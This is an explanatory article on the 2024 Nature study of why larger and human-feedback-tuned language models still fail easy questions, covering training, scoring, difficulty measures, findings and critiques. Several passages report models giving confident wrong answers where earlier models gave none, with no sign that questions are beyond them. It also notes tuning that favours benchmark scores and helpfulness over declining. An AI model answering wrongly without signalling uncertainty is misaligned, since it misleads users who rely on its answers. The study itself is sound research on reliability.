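# Why larger and human-feedback-tuned language models can fail easy questions while improving on hard ones

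## What does it mean for a model to get worse on easy questions?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Over several years, developers have made these models larger and then trained them further on people's judgements of which responses are good. The newer models solve problems that the older ones could not, but they still fail some questions that almost anyone would call easy. On some of these, they give a wrong answer where an older model gave no usable answer.

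*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) introduces the problem with an example about addition. Early language models failed at sums as small as 20 + 183, which did little harm because nobody used them for addition. A few generations later, models appear to manage sums of 50-digit numbers, so people start to treat them as calculators. Then a model gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong (the answer is 4005), though it may get "3913 + 92 =" right. This example is an illustration from the paper's introduction, not a measured result, but it shows why it is hard to say whether the model got worse. The model is plainly better at addition than its predecessor, yet people are more likely to end up with a wrong answer to a small sum because they now rely on it for addition.

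### From raw text to a chatbot

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model works through an enormous amount of text, predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

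Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if continuing a list of questions. Even a strong base model can drift off topic. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

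Scaling means training a model with more parameters, more data and more computation. A larger model can share its design with a smaller one. For example, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT models used the same architecture at 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

The work on those InstructGPT models also shaped the standard method for turning a base model into an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, and hired about 40 contractors. The first step was instruction tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 training prompts. After this kind of training, the model answers the question about France with "Paris" instead of another question.

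Instruction tuning gives the model one particular response to imitate, token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works on whole responses and on the difference between better and worse ones. The model writes several responses to the same prompt and a contractor ranks them, between four and nine at a time; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From these comparisons Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, the reward, instead of text. They fitted it so that the gap between the rewards of two responses, A and B, gives the probability that a contractor prefers A:

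$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards mean a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

The last step runs without people. The language model (the "policy", in reinforcement learning terms) generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this. Optimizing only for the score can produce text that scores well but reads badly, so they subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the instruction-tuned model. The reward is a prediction of preference, so an answer's truth affects it only to the extent that the contractors noticed and cared about truth when they ranked responses.

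Training recipes have since become much more complex. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as products of many rounds of training, some of which reward answers that a program can check, such as the result of a maths problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from these later rounds of training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Making a model larger and training it on human feedback are therefore separate changes, and a new model may differ from an old one in both and in several other ways.

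### Right, wrong and no answer

Models are usually scored on accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 70% on 100 questions. On the other 30, the first outputs "I don't know" and the second outputs plausible but false answers. A user of the first model can see which 30 questions to look up elsewhere, but a user of the second has to check all 100.

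Zhou and colleagues sort responses into correct, avoidant (containing no answer) and incorrect. Comparing correct responses with all others emphasizes accuracy, regardless of the harm errors may do, while comparing incorrect responses with all others emphasizes reliability. Other evaluations use similar categories. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, grades responses as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and reports the share correct both out of all questions and out of those the model attempted.

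Benchmarks draw the lines between these classes differently. *Cortex* (2026), which still uses the SimpleQA grading scheme, counts an incomplete answer as incorrect and an answer too vague to make any factual claim as not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge across many fields, puts partial answers in a separate class. A response that gives the right decade when the question asks for a year could therefore be classified differently under different rules, which would change the error rate.

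There is a further distinction inside the avoidant class, and a lot hangs on it. Zhou and colleagues count every response without an answer as avoidance, including text that fails to answer only by accident, such as the base model's second question about capitals. Abstention is narrower. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on the subject, defines it as refusal to answer, with "I don't know" as the plain case, and expressly leaves out responses that ignore the question or reframe it; those are failures to follow instructions. (Its definition is still fairly generous, since it takes in some expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm.)

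Garbled text can defensibly be counted as avoidance alongside "I don't know", or left out. Counting both makes sense from the user's side, because garbled text is nearly as good a warning. But the two reflect different behavior in the model, and a single figure for avoidance doesn't distinguish them. If a base model avoids 40 questions by rambling and its tuned successor avoids two, avoidance has collapsed, but no caution has been lost because the rambling involved none. If the base model had instead abstained on those 40 questions, the same numbers would mean that training had removed something valuable.

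### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that newer models do worse on easy questions may have any of these in mind:

1. Accuracy on easy questions falls. The old model got 80 out of 100 right and the new one gets 75. Call this decline.
2. Accuracy on easy questions stays flat, or creeps up, while accuracy on hard questions rises a lot. Call this lag.
3. Wrong answers replace non-answers, so that errors become more common even as accuracy rises. Call this substitution.

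Only decline means that the user gets fewer right answers to easy questions. Lag compares results on two sets of questions, and it can arise partly because a model that starts at 95% on the easy set has only five points left to gain. Substitution doesn't show up when answers are recorded only as right or not right.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. An old model and a new one get the same 100 easy questions, and the top half of the table shows their responses.

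| Invented figures, 100 easy questions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 70 |
| Avoidant | 40 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 28 |
| Accuracy: correct out of all responses | 50% | 70% |
| Error rate: incorrect out of all responses | 10% | 28% |
| Errors among answered questions: incorrect out of correct plus incorrect | 17% | 29% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses: incorrect out of avoidant plus incorrect | 20% | 93% |

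Accuracy has risen by 20 points, so there is no decline. The example contains no set of hard questions, so it can't show whether there is lag. It does clearly show substitution, though the apparent size depends heavily on the denominator. The error rate has nearly tripled, while the share in the last row, which Zhou and colleagues call ultracrepidarianism (an old word for giving opinions beyond one's knowledge), has risen from one in five to almost all.

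Published names for these ratios are inconsistent. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would give the new model 28%. *AA-Omniscience* uses the same term for wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which would give it 93%. A single summary score can also hide the problem. The SimpleQA paper suggests combining its two measures in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct out of all questions and the share correct out of attempted ones. With the invented figures, that score rises from 62.5 to about 70.7, so a reader who saw only the score would conclude that the new model was simply better.

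Whether the new model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a non-answer earns nothing and a wrong answer carries some penalty. The new model has 20 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty is below 20/18, or about 1.1 points. For someone brainstorming quiz questions, the penalty is probably lower than that. For someone checking a dose of medicine, it is far higher, and the old model, with its 50% accuracy, is safer.

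The totals in the table do not show whether the new model has lost an ability, because they could come about in two different ways. The new model may still get right every question the old one got right and get wrong every question it got wrong, while answering 20 of the 38 questions it no longer avoids correctly and 18 incorrectly. In that case, errors among answered questions rise from 17% to 29% because the new model attempts questions the old one skipped. Alternatively, the new model may get ten questions wrong that the old one got right, and get thirty others right that the old one did not. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the models question by question.

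### Easy by which yardstick?

All three claims need a way of deciding which questions are easy, and there are several, which do not always agree.

One way to measure how hard a question is for people is to ask them how likely they, or others, would be to fail it. This is expected human failure, and it suits concerns about misplaced trust, because people decide what to hand over to a model partly by how hard the task looks. It is also the measure behind people's surprise at the 3913 + 92 example. Another way is to give people the questions and count how many fail, which gives measured human failure. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for word puzzles, with data from 10,000 solvers per puzzle of the *New York Times* game Spelling Bee. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a trick question looks easy but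 catches most of the people who try it, so it ranks as easy by expected failure and hard by measured failure.

A quicker way to measure difficulty is to use a feature of the question itself, such as the number of digits in a sum. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) includes question length, the number of reasoning steps and the level of schooling required among its measures. A program can often compute such features for thousands of questions without human effort. But someone has to choose the feature, and the choice can change which question counts as easier. By number of digits, 3913 + 92 is easier than 1111 + 2222, because it has six digits rather than eight. By number of carries it is harder, because it has two and the other sum has none, and most people doing the sums on paper would also find it harder.

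Difficulty can also be measured without human ratings. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) rank questions using the results of thousands of language models and a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They do this because models can struggle with tasks that people find easy, such as counting, so human ratings may not reflect what is hard for a model.

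That measure is sensible for choosing training data, which is what Kordi and colleagues wanted it for, but it is much less useful here. If "easy" means "most models get it right", then by definition models in general can hardly fail easy questions, and there is no puzzle to explain. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) separate human-labelled from model-derived difficulty, and they describe the puzzle as models solving complex problems yet often failing on "seemingly simpler ones". These problems are simpler to a person, and whether we judge that by what people expect, how they perform or a count of digits can change which of a model's failures count as failures on easy questions.

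## What did the 2024 Nature study measure, and what did it find?

Zhou and colleagues studied whether people can predict which questions a language model will get wrong. People and models find different things difficult, and in 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish". It has not diminished, according to the press release for the study, Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. The team put the same questions to 32 models and classified each response as correct, avoidant or incorrect. They then looked at how the share of each type changed between questions that people expect to be easy and those they expect to be hard.

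### Three families of models

Ten of the models belong to OpenAI's GPT series: four GPT-3 base models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, three successors in the text-davinci series, GPT-3.5-turbo, and the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Another ten are Meta's: four sizes of the first LLaMA, three of LLaMA-2, and a chat version of each LLaMA-2 model. The other twelve come from BigScience, an open scientific project that built BLOOM in six sizes, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to make BLOOMz. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. An outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) blames the journal for this, because it took 15 months to publish the paper after receiving it in June 2023.

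Seventeen of the 32 models are base models and 15 are fine-tuned; Zhou and colleagues call the two groups "raw" and "shaped-up". The fine-tuned models were trained in different ways. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by supervised training on responses that people wrote and on the best of the models' own output, and used RLHF only for text-davinci-003. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had some form of RLHF, which OpenAI has not described in detail, and a filter on their outputs. The LLaMA-2 chat models had RLHF and several kinds of safety training. BLOOMz had neither, and its developers instead trained BLOOM further on instructions for many tasks. Human feedback therefore can't fully explain any behavior that all 15 fine-tuned models share.

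### Five tasks

The questions come from five tasks, ranging from sums with one right answer to office work with long outputs. The last two columns of the table give examples and their difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Items | Feature used for difficulty | Easier example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120: 35.25 | A 22-digit number plus a 20-digit number: 98.67 |
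| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | "efe": 18.42 | "elmtweoascnednkg": 96.78 |
| Locality | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Largest city less than 27 km from Toronto: 91.66 | Largest city less than 39 km from Akil: 99.87 |
| Science | 1,000 elementary, 544 graduate-level | Human ratings of difficulty | What light shining through a diamond can do: 37.02 | Missing reagents in a chemical synthesis: 99.97 |
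| Transforms | 730 | Length of input and output, and the edits between them | Give the domain of an email address: 39.49 | List a patient's drugs from a medical history, in alphabetical order: 64.76 |

The anagrams are shuffled common English words, up to 100 of each length from 3 to 20 letters. A locality question names a city and a distance of up to 1,000 km, and the model has to give the most populous city within that distance. The science questions are multiple-choice. The elementary ones come from OpenBookQA, and the graduate-level ones come from GPQA, whose questions are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. The transforms cover 73 tasks, such as reformatting data or rescheduling a conference, with ten instances of each.

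The team generated 5,000 addition problems by drawing the length of each number at random between 1 and 100 digits. They then removed sums of two long numbers (those whose lengths had a harmonic mean above 50) because these would have made too many of the problems hard. This method produces very few sums of the kind people do in daily life. Only about a dozen in 5,000 would pair two numbers of five digits or fewer.

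### From carries and letters to a scale of expected failure

For four of the tasks, the team needed a feature of the question to represent human difficulty. They considered several candidates for each task, drawn partly from psychology research. For example, more digits and more carries slow people down in addition, and anagrams get harder with length, rarer letters and more thorough shuffling. The team then surveyed participants, mostly non-experts, about their expectations of failure, and kept the feature that correlated best with those expectations. For the science task, the team instead combined two existing sets of human ratings of the questions.

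Carries, letters and city names have no common unit, so Zhou and colleagues converted each feature into the percentage of people whom the participants expected to fail. They did this with a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 100 in an S shape and has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. For a question whose feature has the value $x$, the difficulty is

$$d(x) = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(a + bx)}}$$

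The published examples are enough to recover the curve for addition. The sum 24427 + 7120 has one carry and a difficulty of 35.25, and 47309068053 + 95464 has three carries and a difficulty of 65.04. These two points give $a \approx -1.22$ and $b \approx 0.61$, and the resulting curve correctly gives 98.67 for the long sum in the table, which has nine carries. For a sum with no carries it gives about 23, so people expect almost a quarter of the population to get even the easiest additions in the study wrong. For "Add 3913 and 92", the two-carry sum that the paper uses to introduce the problem, it gives about 50.

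Difficulty depends only on the number of carries, so 13 + 9 has the same difficulty rating as 24427 + 7120, and adding a two-digit number to a sixty-digit one can rank as very easy. Most of the low-carry sums in the study probably pair a short number with a much longer one, because of how the team drew the numbers' lengths.

The same method works for anagrams, where a five-letter puzzle has a published value of about 32. But in the locality task, even the question about Toronto, a well-known city, has a value of 91.66, which means people expect nearly everyone to fail it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the values are high on some tasks because the general public can't answer many of the questions, and they advise against reading much into small differences.

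To draw their curves, the researchers ranked the items within each task by difficulty and split the ranking into 30 equal-sized bins. The questions in a task's easiest bin may still be hard. For short anagrams and elementary science, "fails on easy questions" means roughly what it seems to mean, but for locality it mostly means failing on the less hard questions.

### Fifteen ways to ask

The models received every item in 15 wordings, which the team took or adapted from textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. Some are instructions, such as "Make the addition of 24427 and 7120." Others are unfinished sentences, like "The sum of 47309068053 and 95464 is", which suit a base model much better because the answer is the natural continuation.

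The team set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, to zero throughout. A model then takes the most probable token each time, so differences between the 15 responses come almost entirely from the wording of the prompt. The team gave the models no system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question). They also capped response length, for example at 72 tokens for an anagram, after checking that about 99% of responses would have room for the answer.

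This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to grade by hand, so the team wrote rules and text-matching patterns to find the answer in a response, even a long-winded one, and label the response correct, avoidant or incorrect.

### Six indicators

Zhou and colleagues summarize each model with three measures. They compute each measure once for correctness and once for what they call prudence, which covers every response that isn't a wrong answer, including gibberish.

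The simplest measure is the proportion. In the earlier invented example of 100 easy questions, the old model is correct on 50% and prudent on 90%. The new model is more correct, at 70%, but less prudent, at 72%.

Prompting stability measures whether the outcome survives a change of wording. For correctness, it is the average of two conditional probabilities:

$$s_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{correct again} \mid \text{correct}) + P(\text{not correct again} \mid \text{not correct})\right]$$

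Here "again" means for the same question in a wording picked at random from the 15, possibly the same one. Suppose a model gets question A right in all 15 wordings and question B right in 3, for a total of 18 correct responses. A second pick is certain to be right for A and has a 3/15, or 0.2, chance of being right for B. The first probability is therefore (15 × 1 + 3 × 0.2)/18 = 0.867. All 12 responses that are not correct belong to B, which has 15 wordings, so the second probability is 12/15, or 0.8. The average of the two probabilities is 0.833.

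This average can't go below 0.5, which it reaches when every question has the same chance of success. For example, if the model answered A and B each correctly in 9 of 15 wordings, the two probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.4. Zhou and colleagues therefore convert the range 0.5 to 1 into a scale from 0 to 100, so 0.833 becomes 67. A model that gets A right in every wording and B wrong in every wording scores 100, so a high score doesn't require good answers.

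Difficulty concordance is the least familiar of the three. It comes from Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, who distinguish how capable a system is from how its successes are spread over difficulty. A model with perfect concordance succeeds on everything up to some level and fails on everything beyond it, so a plot of its success against difficulty looks like a cliff. If success instead falls along a smooth logistic curve, the measure equals the slope of the curve at its steepest point. Zhou and colleagues convert a slope $x$ into a score of $100x/(x+1)$, so a slope of 1 gives 50 and a sheer drop gives 100. (For the multiple-choice science questions, they first subtract a quarter of all the answers a model gives, to allow for lucky guesses.)

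Improving a model can lower its concordance. Suppose an old model gets 80% of easy questions right, 40% of medium ones and no hard ones, while its successor gets 80%, 70% and 60%. The successor is at least as accurate at every level, but its accuracy varies less with difficulty, so its concordance is lower. This is a disadvantage for users, because the difficulty of a question is now a weaker guide to whether the answer will be right.

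### More correct answers, mainly to harder questions

Zhou and colleagues report six findings: two about difficulty, two about avoidance and two about wording. Unsurprisingly, the larger and fine-tuned models also give more correct responses in all three families.

The first finding is that human expectations of difficulty are a useful guide to where a model will fail. Every model's correctness drops noticeably as difficulty rises, and the two are strongly correlated except for the BLOOM models on addition. People who trust a model less on questions that look harder are, on average, right to do so, though the study's title makes this easy to miss.

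The second finding is that models still fail on the easiest questions, and that most of the improvement has come on harder ones. This is consistent with the high correlations, because a rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls as difficulty rises, not how high it starts. If a model's accuracy fell by exactly one point per bin, from 60% in the easiest to 31% in the hardest, the rank correlation between difficulty and accuracy would be perfect, but the model would still fail 40% of the easiest questions.

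Some models do poorly even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model, including the 70-billion-parameter chat version, reaches 60% correct at the lowest difficulty. Failures on easy questions are especially clear on anagrams for the GPT models, on science for LLaMA, and on locality and transforms for both. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, accuracy rose mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. It did not clearly improve on easy ones, but this isn't evidence that it declined.

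The fine-tuned models also have lower difficulty concordance for correctness than the base models. They answer more questions correctly, but their failures are harder to predict from a question's difficulty. A lag like GPT-4's would lower concordance even if the model had not become worse at any easy question.

Science is the only task that clearly breaks this pattern. GPT-4's results there are almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty, and about two-thirds of the science questions are elementary. Zhou and colleagues still say that the latest models in every family fail to secure a reliable operating area, by which they mean a range of difficulty with no errors. GPT-4's science results come close to that standard but don't meet it.

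In a supplementary document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected further examples from models released too late for the study. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On the study's scale, the first anagram has a difficulty of about 99 and the second about 32. The researchers rightly describe these examples as anecdotal, since they show that a model can solve a very hard item and still fail an easy one, but not how often this happens.

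### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

The third finding is that larger and fine-tuned models avoid fewer questions and give more wrong answers instead. In the GPT family, avoidance falls drastically between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, and incorrect answers replace much of it. Avoidance rises slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappears in GPT-4. The change between the first and last LLaMA models is smaller but still clear.

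The study's evidence for substitution, in which answers replace avoidance, is much stronger than its evidence for decline. Substitution appears in all three model families, and the prudence proportion captures it directly. The fine-tuned models give more correct answers and more wrong answers than the base models, and both increases come from a smaller avoidant share. However, the published curves give only the shares for each bin, so they don't show what happened to the particular questions that a base model avoided.

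The base models tended to avoid questions by producing text that nobody could read as an answer, so much of the avoidance that disappeared was not caution. The fine-tuned models more often avoid a question by saying that they don't know. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, but they find it inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

One might hope that the remaining avoidance would at least fall in the right places. A sensible person asked to add two 80-digit numbers in their head would decline, and the same person would happily add 20 and 183. The fourth finding is that the models don't behave like this: errors increase with difficulty, but avoidance mostly doesn't. There are weak correlations for the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science, and for a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. In some other cases avoidance rises at first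 and then levels off while the questions go on getting harder. It rarely grows faster than the share of wrong answers. (People don't fill the gap either: in a second survey, participants who checked model outputs often accepted wrong answers to questions that they could see were hard.)

Zhou and colleagues regard this as central to the reliability problem. A user could work safely with a model that never failed below some level of difficulty, or with one that always declined to answer above some level. The researchers found no range of difficulty in which errors were unlikely, either because the models answered correctly or because they declined to answer.

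### Wording matters less, but it still matters

Fine-tuning made the models more stable, meaning that their answers depended less on how a prompt was worded. GPT-3 davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, was highly sensitive to wording, even on an unambiguous task like addition. The fine-tuned GPT models were much less sensitive, while the LLaMA chat models improved only modestly on their base versions. But stability varies between models and levels of difficulty (the fifth finding), so users may still have to search for a wording that works.

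GPT-3 davinci and the LLaMA base models could solve some easy questions, but only with carefully chosen wordings. The main curves average over all 15 wordings, so they understate what these models could do with the best ones. Some of the gain in correctness after fine-tuning may therefore come from understanding the request better, not from better arithmetic or spelling. This would fit the purpose of instruction tuning, but the averages alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

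The sixth finding is that some wordings depart from the average trend and produce fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones. A user who tries out a few phrasings on difficult problems could easily choose one of these and then get more wrong answers to simple questions.

### Is it size or fine-tuning?

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 ada in both size and fine-tuning, so the LLaMA and BLOOM families are more useful for separating the two effects. Three LLaMA-2 models and all six BLOOM models have a base version and a fine-tuned version that share the same pretraining data and design. Any difference between the two versions must therefore come from changes made after pretraining.

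To study the effect of scale, Zhou and colleagues plotted the models against their training compute, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with decimals). Compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The plots cover the 26 models with a known compute figure, from GPT-3 ada at 6.4 × 10²⁰ operations to the largest LLaMA-2 models at 8.1 × 10²³, about 1,260 times as many. Base and fine-tuned models have separate trend lines.

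At a given amount of compute, the fine-tuned models avoid far fewer questions and give far more wrong answers than the base models. Even among the base models, the share of incorrect answers rises considerably with compute, and the share of correct answers rises too. Plausibly, a small base model fails to recognize a question as something to answer, while a large one recognizes it and tries to answer it.

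The third plot shows ultracrepidarianism, the percentage of non-correct responses that are wrong rather than avoidant, which increases strongly with scale. It is the easiest plot to misread, because this percentage can rise without wrong answers becoming more common. For example, if one model gives 20 correct, 60 avoidant and 20 incorrect responses, and a larger one gives 60, 20 and 20, ultracrepidarianism doubles from 25% to 50%, although both models give the same number of wrong answers. This can't fully explain the increase for the base models, because their wrong answers did become more common. For the fine-tuned models, Zhou and colleagues say only that incorrectness does not decrease with scale, so a rise in ultracrepidarianism would be weaker evidence that they give more wrong answers.

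The comparison is also limited as evidence about human feedback, because only the three LLaMA-2 pairs involve RLHF, and those models received instruction tuning and safety training as well. The BLOOM pairs isolate instruction tuning, except that Zhou and colleagues compressed the largest BLOOMz model to fit on their hardware but didn't compress its base version. The plots leave out the fine-tuned GPT models because the team had no compute figures for them. This analysis therefore can't show whether size or fine-tuning caused the near-disappearance of avoidance in GPT-4, probably the study's best-known result.

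Zhou and colleagues suspect that the results arose because developers aimed for high benchmark scores, which a model can reach without getting every easy question right, and a helpful manner, which discourages it from declining to answer. They don't claim that enlarging models or tuning them with human feedback has to make them less reliable.

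## Did the study show that easy questions got worse?

Zhou and colleagues don't report in their Nature study that bigger models get fewer simple questions right than smaller ones. They write in their abstract that questions that are easy for people are also easy for the models. In their list of findings, they write that problems with easy questions "persist", not that they grow. *New Scientist* covered the study under the headline "AIs get worse at answering simple questions as they get bigger", which, taken literally, means that performance declined. John passed excerpts on to a mailing list in *Bad news for anybody who claims that larger amounts of data improve*.

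The phrase "less reliable" in the paper's own title is easier to defend, because the paper calls a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and plan around. In that sense, the fine-tuned models are less reliable because their difficulty concordance is lower, even though their accuracy rose. Co-author Wout Schellaert uses the same sense in the press release from Universitat Politècnica de València, where he calls the models "increasingly unreliable from a human point of view". The claim is about how predictable the models' errors are, but the headline presents it as a claim about their ability.

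### Decline, lag and substitution in the data

The study provides little evidence that accuracy on easy questions fell. In the main text, Zhou and colleagues do not report a drop between any two models, even from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, where they saw no clear improvement.

That doesn't exclude small declines on particular tasks, which would be hard to see in the published curves. The 730 transforms are split into 30 bins of about 24 questions each, and the anagrams into bins of about 52. If a model can solve 60% of easy transforms in general, its score on a random 24 of them will typically be off by about 10 points either way. A difference of a few points between two models in the easiest bin therefore means little by itself. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, since both answered the same 24. Anyone can do this, because Zhou and colleagues have released the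 questions, responses and grades.

Averaging over 15 wordings could also hide a decline. Because some base models needed a carefully chosen wording, a fine-tuned model could score higher than its base version on average but lower on the wording that worked best for the base version. That would be a decline for a user who had already found that wording, but not necessarily for others.

The evidence is much stronger that performance on easy questions improved less than on hard ones. The main doubt is whether this was only because easy questions left little room to improve. That may be true for science, where GPT-4 was already almost perfect on the easy questions. But no LLaMA model reached 60% at the lowest difficulty, so those models all had more than 40 points left to gain.

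The headline is closest to right when wrong answers replace avoidance, provided that "worse at answering" means "more likely to give a wrong answer". But Zhou and colleagues report the marked rise in wrong answers only for the tasks as a whole, not separately for the easiest questions. The earlier models probably avoided some of those questions too, because avoidance mostly didn't depend on difficulty, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

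### Did the models lose any caution?

The base models mostly avoided questions by accident, rather than because they recognized their limits. Newer models "avoid" fewer questions because training removed much of this accidental avoidance. If anything, training made the models a little more cautious.

This is a serious objection to one reading of the study, but it doesn't change the error rates. Zhou and colleagues describe avoidance as a buffer whose disappearance may lead people to trust a model too much at first, "intentionally or not". They also compare the newer models partly with an expectation that those models would decline questions beyond their abilities. The newer models failed to meet it, even if no earlier model had met it either.

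The objection matters most for choosing a remedy. If fine-tuning had removed cautious behavior that the base models already showed, developers might restore it by changing or reversing that step, but if the base models never showed it, developers have to train it in.

The *New Scientist* article describes "shaping up" as fine-tuning in response to human feedback, but the six BLOOMz models weren't tuned that way. The three exact pairs that do involve RLHF are from the LLaMA family, where the shift from avoidance to wrong answers was less pronounced. Zhou and colleagues report a clear shift between the first LLaMA model and the last, but those models differ in size (6.7 billion parameters against 70 billion), training data and tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

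### Old models and new anecdotes

The most common complaint when the study came out was that its models were out of date. Two of the experts who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia and Pablo Haya of the Autonomous University of Madrid, specifically noted that it did not include OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained to write out a chain of steps before answering. At the time, o1 had been available for only two weeks.

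Haya thought it reasonable to apply the conclusions to GPT-4o and Llama 3, because their developers had built them in much the same way as their predecessors. He thought the conclusions might not apply to o1, which used a different approach to training and use, aimed at the kind of problem in the study. He also tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview by hand and found a significant improvement on those that GPT-4 had failed. Josep Curto, also of the Open University of Catalonia, listed the missing models as a limitation but was more forgiving, since new ones appear every week and researchers have to settle on a list at some point.

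Zhou and colleagues concede in the paper that they left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and that these "may show different dynamics". But in an accompanying document of further examples, they argue that the same problems persist in o1-preview, o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

For each of these four models, the paper shows two pairs of questions. In each pair, the model solves a very hard question and then fails a much easier one from the same task. For example, o1-preview solved an anagram of "electroluminescence" but failed one of "yummy", which Llama 3.1 405B also failed. o1-mini failed a simple transform whose answer was the date 17-07-2004, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed a locality question whose answer was Munich. In other examples, a model answers correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another.

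Nobody can estimate a failure rate from examples like these. The study has 100 five-letter anagrams and 15 wordings, so a full run would produce 1,500 responses. A model that solves 99% of them would fail about 15 times. Someone looking for a striking failure could find one whether the model solved 99% or 60%. The team also ran three of the four models through their ordinary chat interfaces, where repeating a question can produce a different response.

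Their examples of missing abstention are a little more informative, because the team drew the questions at random from the hardest 1% in each task. The o1 models often worked for between 50 and more than 140 seconds, then gave a wrong answer with no indication that the question was beyond them. But the document contains only failures, with no count of how many questions the team tried.

Haya's informal test has the same weakness, because a model that does well on a handful of published examples may still fail often on the thousands of questions they were drawn from. Neither he nor Zhou and colleagues had a failure rate for o1-preview. Getting one required systematic tests of reasoning models, which came later.

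### Who asks a chatbot for anagrams?

Kaltenbrunner also objected that anagrams, additions and geographical puzzles are particularly hard for language models, and he doubted that many people use the models for them. Anagrams, for instance, depend on individual letters, while a model receives its text in larger chunks. A model could make many errors on such a task but few on the questions people actually ask.

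Zhou and colleagues chose anagrams because psychologists have used them to study problem solving since 1916, so much is known about what makes one hard for people. The models' failures on easy transforms, which imitate common office uses, suggest that the effect isn't confined to word games. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how often people use each kind of prompt, so we can't use their error rates to estimate how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

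The paper uses a failed addition problem to introduce the issue, but does not list addition among the tasks where failure on easy questions was especially evident.

Of the "easy" questions on that list, the anagrams are the most clearly easy, since three-letter words alone are enough to fill nearly two of the 30 bins. The locality questions are too hard to count as simple. Excluding them narrows the evidence for failure on easy questions but doesn't eliminate it.

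The lack of experts among the study's participants, which Curto counted as a limitation, is partly a strength for judging which questions are easy. A headline about "simple questions" refers to what seems simple to the public, and a panel of geographers would have made the locality questions look easier than they are for most users.

Curto also raised the possibility that models have seen the answers to public tests during training, which would inflate their scores. The elementary science questions, on which GPT-4 was nearly perfect, come from a dataset published in 2018, while the additions, anagrams and locality questions were new. Some of GPT-4's success on easy science questions may therefore come from memory, which would make science, the study's one exception, weaker than it appears.

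### The model that seemed to forget its primes

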